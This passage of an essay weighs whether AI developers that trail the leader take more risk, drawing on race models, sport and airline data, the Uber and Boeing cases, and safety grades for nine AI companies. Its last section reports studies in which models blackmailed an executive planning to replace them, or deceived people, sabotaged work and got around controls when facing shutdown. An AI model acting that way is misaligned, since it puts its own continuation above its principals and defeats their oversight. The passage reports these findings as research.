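With these payoffs, a player should build regardless of what its rival does if the chance of destruction is below 45%, do whatever its rival does if the chance is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is above 90%.

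Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and extinction is surely worse than losing to a rival. If destruction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold drops to about 8%. The upper one stays at 90%, because once the rival has built the AI, the danger exists whether or not the other developer builds it too. Over most of the range, the right choice depends on what a developer expects its rival to do. Two developers that wrongly expect each other to build will both do so, though both would have preferred that neither did.

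In these games the risk is the same whoever builds AGI. Grace's next model allows for a difference in care by giving a developer a rival that spends nothing on safety. An unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The developer has a 50% chance of finishing first if it spends everything on speed and no chance if it spends everything on safety, but half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival.

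The developer should still put everything into safety. If half the benefit gives the rival's AGI an even chance of being aligned, and a mediocre future is worth 5% of the best one, racing yields about 86% of the best possible outcome on average. Safety work yields about 91%, even though the careless rival is then certain to win. If no safety work reached the rival, the two strategies would be almost equal. The result depends on how similar the developers are once they have the same safety methods. Grace assumes the rival is only slightly more likely to use its victory badly, and someone who expects a rival to rule as a tyrant would get a different answer. She does not think her models are very good, only better than the intuition that a reckless rival is always a reason to hurry.

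Grace also doubts that who builds the AI matters as much as people in the field think. If superhuman AI has unacceptable values and pursues them aggressively, the feelings of the people who switch it on make little difference. Her later article, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023), adds that the AI itself may win the race.

### Whether careful people should leave

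In an open letter of October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) observes that each American company believes it must build self-improving AI first because only it will use the technology morally, and that all of them say the United States must get there before China. He rejects both arguments, writing that neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. Revkin (2026) reports in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar judgement of the two companies when he resigned a month before Bengio's letter.

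Bengio admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he suspects that researchers at the companies do the same. But he also has an interest, because he is recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, which has more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. LawZero has no shareholders, which removes one source of pressure. Like the founders of other organisations before it, Bengio thinks the developers in the lead are not careful enough.

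If people took his advice, the companies would lose the staff who care most about safety. Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped between leaving, which would let less conscientious people take their places, and staying, which would risk taking part in enormous harm. Their reasoning applies the urgency argument's premise to a single job, and it has the same weakness, since the researcher has to guess how much worse the replacement would be. Benton left for METR because he thinks the companies won't restrain themselves while outsiders can't see what they are doing.

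Carlsmith gives the fullest defence of staying, though he grants most of Bengio's case. He thinks nobody would be justified in building superintelligence now, except perhaps by the likelihood that someone else will build it anyway. But he expects to have influence at Anthropic, where he helps write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave, and to learn how people do alignment work in practice after years of writing about it from outside. He thinks a leading company can do things that an outsider can't, such as showing others how to test for danger, sharing evidence of it credibly and supporting regulation. On balance he feels worse about an industry without Anthropic than about one with it, though he is less sure than he would like. He also thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race on its own, and he is not confident that it would.

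There is some evidence that setting an example works. In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety framework setting out which dangers it would test for and what it would do if it found them. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were pressing for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example may not be the only reason they followed. Zarkesh is more doubtful about Anthropic's influence now, and argues in the letter that its standards may have little effect on companies that do not trust it, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). Zarkesh also points to a rival, OpenAI, which in November 2026 published closely guarded measurements of how fast its models were improving, without assurance that others would follow. OpenAI may, however, have expected to benefit from a slowdown based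 on those measurements.

A company that justifies being at the frontier by saying it sets a good example assumes that followers can become more careful. The more careful they become, the less reason the company has to act before they catch up.

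## Whether being behind makes competitors take more risk

Several economic models and some data from sport suggest that competitors just behind the leader take more risk than the leader does. The evidence about competitors far behind is more mixed. But in the best-known model of an AI race, the leader causes the disaster by cutting its precautions because a follower is close.

### How a close follower makes the leader less safe

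*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.

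Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to another. A team values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. At enmity 0, the team does not care who builds the AI, so it values a rival's success at 1, the same as its own. At enmity 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams' choices depend on what they know. Armstrong and his co-authors solve the model for three cases. With no information, teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, each team knows everyone's.

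Suppose two teams have public information, a capability lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The follower can win by choosing a level just below 0.4, because the lower safety makes up for its lower capability. Winning is then worth about 0.4 to the follower. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, so losing is worth only 0.3. The follower therefore undercuts the leader, and the leader has to lower its own safety to stay ahead.

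The undercutting stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.4. The follower would then have to go down to 0.2 to win, so winning would be worth 0.2. Losing is also worth 0.2, because it gives the follower a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, so the follower gains nothing by going lower. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

The same reasoning works for any lead D and enmity e. If the leader's safety is s, the follower has to go below s − D to win, and losing is worth s(1 − e). Undercutting pays as long as s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which is the same as s being greater than D/e. So the leader can afford a safety level of D/e, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, this gives:

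| Lead | Leader's safety | Level the follower must go below to win | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

In every row, the follower has to be less safe than the leader to win, as the urgency argument's premise would suggest. But the follower does not win, so any disaster comes from the leader's AI, and the leader is unsafe because the follower is close. The difference in safety equals the lead, so as the follower catches up, the two teams become almost equally careless and the danger rises. This supports the claim that all developers become less careful as the gap closes, but gives much less support to the claim that followers are the main danger.

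If the leader cannot influence the follower, the urgency argument holds and the leader is still right to go ahead at a safety level of 0.4. If it took more care, the follower would win with a safety level of about 0.2 or a little more, and a disaster would be more likely. But both teams would be better off if the follower agreed not to undercut a fully safe leader. The leader's expected value would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. Making the teams less hostile would also reduce the risk. With the same lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.2 allows full safety, while an enmity of 1 leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

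With private information, less capable teams do choose to be less safe. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a team with capability 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and a team with capability 0.6 chooses 0.4. The weaker team doesn't know it is behind, but it knows it is weak and so probably needs to hurry. Here too the more capable team always wins, so the weaker team's choice does no harm.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities or their own. Take two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, a range wide enough that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if the teams have no information, 33% if each knows only its own capability (private information), and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities (public information). A leader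 that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions, while a team that knows nothing has no particular reason to. With five teams and public information, the chance of disaster rises to 67%, because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that having more competitors raises the risk that AGI, when it comes, is catastrophic. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. The model produces these results without assuming that any firm is less careful by nature than the others.

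### When the follower gambles

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the follower never gets to use its AI. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) lets the follower deploy a technology it does not yet fully understand. In its model, two states compete for a security advantage, and an accident with the new technology would harm both.

They find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology until it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly close behind the leader, the follower takes less care, gambling that this will give it an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up.

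Suppose a follower could deploy a new cyberweapon today with a 10% chance of disaster. In two years it would know as much as the leader does now, and could deploy the same weapon with a 1% chance of disaster. The follower will wait if it can accept losing, but it may deploy the weapon now if it dreads losing and has a fair chance of winning with it.

This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that being behind itself makes a competitor reckless, but it doesn't fit the urgency argument well. According to that argument, the leader has until its followers catch up to act. But a hostile and capable follower is most dangerous before it catches up. A leader that pulls a little further ahead could make such a follower more desperate, and would have to pull much further ahead before the follower gave up.

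The model also gives a reason to doubt that followers will be safer because they inherit the leader's safety methods. When competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can tempt them to go ahead, which cancels some or all of the benefit. If a follower refuses to deploy a system with a 20% chance of disaster, a remedy that halves the risk may persuade it to deploy, and the risk it imposes on others rises from zero to 10%. Sharing a remedy is therefore most useful when followers would deploy the system anyway, or when the remedy removes nearly all of the risk.

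### When a follower can hurry without adding danger

A follower can also be hastier than the leader without doing harm. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rivals said they agreed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down in this way without a government making them.

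In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from pausing to full speed. Safety knowledge advances independently at a steady pace, slower than a firm developing AI at full speed. The risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

They describe a cautious equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own. The follower always develops at full speed. The leader may advance a little and then pause until either safety knowledge or the follower catches up. If the firms are level and not too far ahead of safety knowledge, they wait for that knowledge to catch up and then advance only as fast as it does. The follower's speed adds no risk until it overtakes the leader, because a more capable AI already exists. Its speed even helps, because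 a leader is more willing to wait for a rival that will soon be level.

Whether this equilibrium exists depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this with an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the model's changing risk. Suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety knowledge advances at half a firm's top speed. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, firms that start level with safety knowledge will not keep pace with it forever. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and caution are equilibria. Above 1, caution is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not.

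In one of their examples the hazard is 0.9, so either outcome is possible. If the leader slows down but its rival keeps racing anyway, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. But if both firms start level and keep pace with safety knowledge, each earns about 16% more than if both race. As in Grace's games, a leader can cause a race by wrongly assuming that its follower will never slow down.

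Unlike Armstrong and his co-authors, Fudenberg and Koh find that openness helps. If firms can hide their latest models for a time, one of them can build a large lead before the other notices, so firms gain more by cheating and caution is harder to sustain. The two results differ because teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level only once. The leader can use information to see how close its rival is, but no team can use it to respond when a rival speeds up. AI companies can respond to one another over months and years, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model is more realistic on this point.

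It is less useful for judging how dangerous followers are, because it assumes that both firms share the same safety knowledge. Under that assumption, a follower that reaches a given capability is never more dangerous than the leader was on reaching it. But if followers copy the leader's capabilities without its safety measures, as Anthropic says distillers do, a follower could cause a disaster while still behind.

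### Gambles in research

Some economists have studied a different kind of risk, in which a firm chooses between steady research and research that might produce a breakthrough or nothing. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses steady research and the follower chooses the uncertain kind.

Suppose a follower is two steps behind with one round left, and the leader will advance one more step. The follower can choose a steady method that moves it forward one step for certain, or an uncertain method that has a 25% chance of moving it forward four steps and otherwise leaves it where it is. Both methods gain one step on average, but the follower is sure to lose with the steady one. With the uncertain one, it wins a quarter of the time, and if the method fails, the follower is no worse off because it would have lost anyway.

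*Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* models two firms racing through two stages of innovation and finds that the follower is more likely to take the riskier path. In Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, patient competitors play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. But under a condition given in that paper, both take risks when neither is too far ahead, so a leader with a small lead would also take risks.

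A follower can pursue uncertain research without being careless. If it spends a year on a new way of training models and the method fails, only the follower loses anything. If the method works, the follower can still test the resulting model for as long as the leader would. Cabral's result is only about how fast firms progress, so it supports the urgency argument only if the uncertain methods are also the dangerous ones. They might be, since nobody has had time to study how systems built by an untried method go wrong.

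### Weightlifters who fall behind

Economists have used athletes to test whether competitors gamble when they are behind. Weightlifters get six attempts and must announce the weight before each one. A heavier weight is worth more but harder to lift, so the announcement shows how much risk the athlete is willing to take. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006.

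Bold athletes might do better or worse than cautious ones, so comparing different athletes would be weak evidence of the effect of rank. Genakos and Pagliero therefore also compared the same athlete at different moments of the same competition. Rankings change so much between attempts that the same athlete is often ahead at one point and behind at another.

Athletes took more risk as they fell from first place to sixth. In sixth place they announced at least 1.8 kg more than they would have in first, which is half the usual increase between attempts. The effect shrank further down, and athletes below seventeenth place took no more risk than the leader. Risk rose most from first place to second and from third to fourth, where an athlete drops out of the medals. Athletes apparently take more risk when success could win them something, and those at the bottom have too little chance of a medal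 to make the risk worthwhile.

If AI developers behave like this, the followers to worry about are the few just behind the leader. Being years behind would not make a follower, such as a university group or a small company, more reckless than the leader, though other factors might. *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts something similar for weak followers, but Cabral and Anderson predict that patient competitors take risks when far behind.

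Leaders chose less risky weights but were worse at lifting them, which is another case in which being more careful is not the same as being safer. At any given weight, an athlete was at least 10% more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero think the leaders performed worse because they were under more pressure.

The pattern may not hold even across sport. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* reports a natural experiment with professional teams that did not find the extra risk-taking that theory predicts from those behind. A weightlifter who fails also harms only his or her own result, while a developer who cuts testing short risks other people's lives. Some developers will care about that, but theoretical models that assume they only want to win leave it out.

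### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) came closer to the question by having people act as companies developing a technology. They recruited participants online, paired them and analysed the choices of 338.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points than Safe, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player in front at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had often chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

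Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title, that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, came from a later, exploratory analysis.

That evidence is weak. When both players had just chosen Safe, being further behind made Unsafe more likely, but the effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and not significant (p = 0.113) in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the effect disappeared or reversed. The rules may also have produced part of the effect, because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Someone who had given up on winning could choose Unsafe for the extra points at no risk.

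The other player's last move predicted choices much better. When the two players were level and a player had last chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe nearly doubled if the rival had just done so. The pattern also held for players who were ahead or behind, which fits the claim that everyone becomes less careful in a close race. It also suggests that a leader that takes a shortcut will lead its followers to take it too, although Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their analysis cannot show that one move caused the next.

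On average, winners had also chosen Unsafe more often than losers. Unsafe was the faster option, so we would expect this if speed helps competitors get ahead.

### Airlines short of money

Companies have more at stake than people playing for points, and airlines are among the few that keep good records of their accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents each year with its profit margin the year before, so that the cost of an accident could not explain a low margin. She also allowed for differences such as the number and length of flights and the airline's experience.

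Less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among small and medium-sized carriers. Rose suggests that a struggling airline may be unable to borrow for maintenance or training, and that one close to bankruptcy has little left to lose in a crash. The finding supports the argument that followers with less to lose will be less careful. But the study compared airlines by profitability, not by whether they were behind their competitors, and a leader in AI can also run short of money because training the most advanced models is so expensive.

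New airlines are closer to the case the urgency argument describes. The United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, and many people feared that new airlines would be less safe than established ones. In 1989 the transport economists Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler compared the two and found no evidence that the new airlines were less safe. But accidents are so rare that only a large difference would have been easy to detect. In Rose's data, an airline had a fatal accident about once every six years on average.

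Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found a different pattern from Rose's. Airlines were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, an accident became 7% less likely. Airlines close to their goal were therefore the most dangerous, perhaps because trimming the maintenance budget can make up a small shortfall but not a large one. The two studies can both be right, since Rose compared levels of profit and Madsen compared airlines' profits with their own goals. If Madsen's pattern carried over to AI, we should worry most when the leader and a rival are so close that a little caution or corner-cutting would change who is ahead.

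Both studies probably understate how much pressure could matter in AI. Airlines must meet minimum standards set by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose inspectors can ground planes, and this limits how much even a desperate airline can cut. AI developers have far fewer binding rules. However, everyone in the airline business understands the risk of skipping maintenance, while AI developers often disagree about whether a precaution is needed.

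### Uber and Waymo

The most often cited example of a reckless follower is Uber's attempt to build self-driving cars. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber started years after Google's project, which became Waymo, and was far behind it. The New York Times reported that month that Uber's cars struggled to drive 13 miles in Arizona without a human taking over, while Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600.

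In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, and the operator in this car was looking at her phone. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

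Waymo's record is much better. By January 2025 its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a driver, and its researchers estimated that the cars had about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Cruise was also trying to catch up with Waymo. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting how safe its cars were.

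So at least two followers in this industry were less careful than the leader. That is enough to support the claim that the least careful of many followers will be less careful than the leader. It is weaker evidence about the average follower, because companies that tested patiently did not make the news.

It is also unclear whether being behind made Uber careless. Uber was the leader in taxi services, and it behaved recklessly there too. In 2017 the New York Times revealed that Uber had used software to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers breaking local rules, and to show them fake cars. A company with that attitude might have been careless with self-driving cars even if it had been ahead. Waymo could be patient because Google's parent company funded it.

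Uber became more careful after the crash. It stopped testing on public roads for months, put a second person back in its cars, and sold its self-driving division in 2020. One death was enough to change its behaviour because the cause was visible and the public knew whose car it was.

### Boeing's answer to Airbus

Boeing was a follower with a great deal to lose when it developed the 737 MAX. In December 2010 its rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular plane with new engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing was considering an entirely new plane, which would have taken longer to develop than an updated 737. The following July, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 planes from Airbus. Within weeks Boeing dropped the new design and decided to put larger engines on the 737, which first flew in the 1960s.

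The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing did not describe it in the pilots' manuals. Boeing also wanted airlines to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed the training. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that the pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to put costs and its schedule ahead of safety.

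Boeing had a lot to lose, as one of the largest manufacturers in the world with a reputation built over a century, but that did not make it careful. The case fits the models of close races better, because Boeing was months behind on one product and could still keep its customers if it hurried. The lead in AI has changed hands too, and a company that has just lost it may feel more pressure to hurry than one that never had it.

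Boeing's mistake was easier to contain than a follower's mistake with AI might be. Investigators had the planes' flight recorders, and regulators around the world grounded every MAX within days of the second crash. If a developer had already published a dangerous model's weights, no regulator could recall the copies.

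## How AI companies compare on safety practice

Evidence from airlines and carmakers can only suggest how AI companies will behave, and comparing AI companies with each other is a more direct test. In mid-2026, the companies that were behind in capability took far fewer precautions than the leading ones, but their models did not always behave worse.

### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The index's 37 indicators, grouped into six areas, cover matters such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. Most of the evidence was public, but the institute also sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered.

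Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Reviewers graded the areas they knew best against a fixed standard and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute converted the grades to points (A = 4, B = 3, C = 2, D = 1, F = 0), averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six areas. The table shows the results beside those of the previous edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

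| Company | Country | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | not graded | 0.33 |

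Anthropic's score equals a C+, and the last three companies failed. Only Meta improved. It rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessments, and the institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. Among the companies graded in both editions, the gap between the top three and the other five grew from 1.3 points to 1.5. Part of that increase may come from changes in the grading, because the institute added two indicators and a reviewer.

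### What separates the top three

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their best models for dangerous abilities and publish their methods. They also test versions that do not refuse requests, which shows what someone could do after getting past the safeguards. All three bring in outside testers and pay people who report security flaws. Meta does some of this, but the reviewers found little of substance to assess at the other five companies.

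The top three companies have all published a safety framework, as have Meta and xAI, but Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have not. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Only Anthropic publishes both the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how those models are meant to behave.

Even these three lack some basic precautions. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after its own staff had used the model widely for some time. The reviewers also criticised the top three and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, the best grade was a D+, and the other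 six companies failed.

The top three companies' lead over the other six is larger in procedures and disclosure than in outcomes. If we convert the letter grades to points, they are ahead by an average of about 2 points in risk assessment, governance and information sharing, but by only 1.4 in current harms, the area that comes closest to measuring outcomes. In current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba received a C−, just below the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind received.

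The grades for current harms combine the models' scores on safety benchmarks with evidence of harm to users. The reviewers cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok to produce sexual images of children on a large scale. They also cited lawsuits alleging that chatbots connected with OpenAI and Google contributed to suicides, and a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety. Including such cases counts against the most popular companies, because a company with hundreds of millions of users will have more of them than one with few, even if its product is no more dangerous.

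### Careless or only secretive

A company with a poor grade may take few precautions, or it may take precautions without disclosing them. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and the institute could not check the claims of the companies that did. Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company that does not answer loses marks for that as well as for whatever it fails to report.

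Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments because they expect the state to tell them what to do. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they could allow for this. But according to that summary, China has no binding national rule that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI, so the law does not substitute for the missing commitments.

Other raters disagree with the index in places. SaferAI, a nonprofit whose checklist the institute uses for safety frameworks, rated Meta above Google DeepMind in 2025, 22% to 20%. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, which measures only disclosure, put IBM first with 95 points out of 100. IBM's models are far behind the frontier, so a company can trail in capability and still be more open than the leaders. But IBM risks less by being open, because its rivals have little to gain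 by copying it.

### Ranking capability against safety

We can see how closely safety follows capability by comparing the index with an independent capability ranking of the same companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score. The next table shows this score for the best model each company had publicly released by 3 June 2026.

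| Company | Capability score | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 158.3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 155.1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 154.6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 150.7 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| xAI | 148.9 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Mistral | 135.3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The formula is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of companies and S is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. Here S is 6 and n is 9, so the correlation is 1 − 36/720, or 0.95. Two unrelated rankings of nine companies would agree this well about once in 5,700 tries.

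Some of the capability ranks are uncertain because Epoch's margins of error overlap for all six companies from Google DeepMind down to xAI. If the true order of those six were the reverse of the table's, which is very unlikely, the correlation would fall to 0.43. Mistral's score is for a model from May 2025, but a newer one would probably leave the company in last place, since Vals AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) ranks the newer model 32nd of 46. The table also leaves out Mythos, which Anthropic had built but not released to the public. Including it would probably put Anthropic first in both rankings and raise the correlation to 0.97.

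Even a correlation this high does not show that being behind makes a company careless. Money can buy both computing power and a large safety team, for example. The sample is also small, with nine companies that the institute chose mainly because they had highly capable models. It leaves out small developers and some large ones, such as Moonshot.

The ranking also compares the companies on a single date, when their models were not equally dangerous. A company whose model is poor at hacking has less reason to test it for hacking, so Mistral's low grade may partly reflect a weak model. But the urgency argument is about what followers do when they reach a capability that the leader already had.

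The two editions of the index allow a rough comparison of companies at similar levels of capability. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's best model had a capability score of about 150, and the company scored 2.31 for safety in the index published that December. By June 2026, Z.ai, DeepSeek and xAI had models within about a point of that capability score, but their safety scores were 0.88, 0.47 and 0.65 respectively. They had documented far fewer precautions than OpenAI had at that stage.

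This is better evidence for the premise than the correlation is. But by the time the three followers reached that level, people had been using similarly capable OpenAI models for about eight months without a catastrophe, so the followers had some reason to think they could safely skip some of OpenAI's precautions. The comparison shows that they took less care, but not that they ran a greater risk.

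### Country, wealth or position

The three failing companies come from the United States, China and France, so nationality alone does not explain the grades. American companies scored 1.78 on average and Chinese ones 0.74, but most of the American companies had more capable models. xAI, the American company closest to the Chinese ones in capability, scored below Z.ai and Alibaba and slightly above DeepSeek. Mistral came last although the European Union has the most extensive AI law of the three regions. But regulators could not yet enforce that law's rules for general-purpose models when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

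Wealth doesn't explain the grades any better. Alibaba is much larger than Z.ai, but their scores differ by only 0.01. xAI failed even though it is part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Testing and safety research are expensive, so companies may need a lot of money to earn the top grades, but wealthy companies evidently don't always spend their money on this work.

Position in the race is the explanation that best fits the companies' safety grades, but the histories of individual companies suggest that it is not the main cause. Anthropic was the first of the top three to publish a safety framework, when it was well behind OpenAI in capability. xAI was near the front in July 2025, when its Grok 4 had the same capability score as OpenAI's o3, but the reviewers gave the company a D that December.

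Meta's case is harder to interpret. Its best capability score rose from 133 in April 2025 to almost 155 a year later, while its safety score rose by only 0.22. We would expect both to rise if companies become more careful as their models become more dangerous. But the reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to risk changed after it reshuffled its leadership, and the new leaders could explain both improvements.

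It also matters which followers are careless. OpenAI, the company closest to Anthropic, scored only 0.38 points lower. In April 2026, DeepSeek's and xAI's best models were slightly less capable than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August, so the two companies were at least eight months behind. A leader worried about them has more time it could use for testing than one worried about its nearest rival.

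### Whether the best-graded companies have the best-behaved models

In 2025, good safety procedures did not reliably produce models that behaved well. Aengus Lynch and researchers at Anthropic had models manage the email of a fictional company, where messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, from the company with the best safety grade, blackmailed him in 96% of runs, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed him in 79%.

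Anthropic's newer models do much better. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 35 simulated jobs in fields such as finance and healthcare. While doing routine tasks, the model learns of a threat to itself or its goals, such as an upcoming shutdown, and has an opportunity to respond by deceiving people, sabotaging work or getting around a control. Nobody asks it to do anything harmful. Each model did every job 25 times, and GPT-5 mini judged the results. A human expert checked 105 of its judgments and mostly agreed with them. The table shows one model from each company.

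| Company | Safety score | Model | Runs with harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-5.5 | 4.2% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.20 | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% |

The two companies with the best grades had the best-behaved models, but Google, which ranked third, had the worst, behind two companies with failing grades. Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of runs, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's result was not a fluke. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the threat and the opportunity, no model misbehaved in more than 1.3% of runs, so the models were reacting to the situation rather than misbehaving at random. The comparison may be unfair to DeepSeek, whose model was about a year older than the others in the table. The latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI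 behaved much better than the versions just before them, and DeepSeek's may have improved too.

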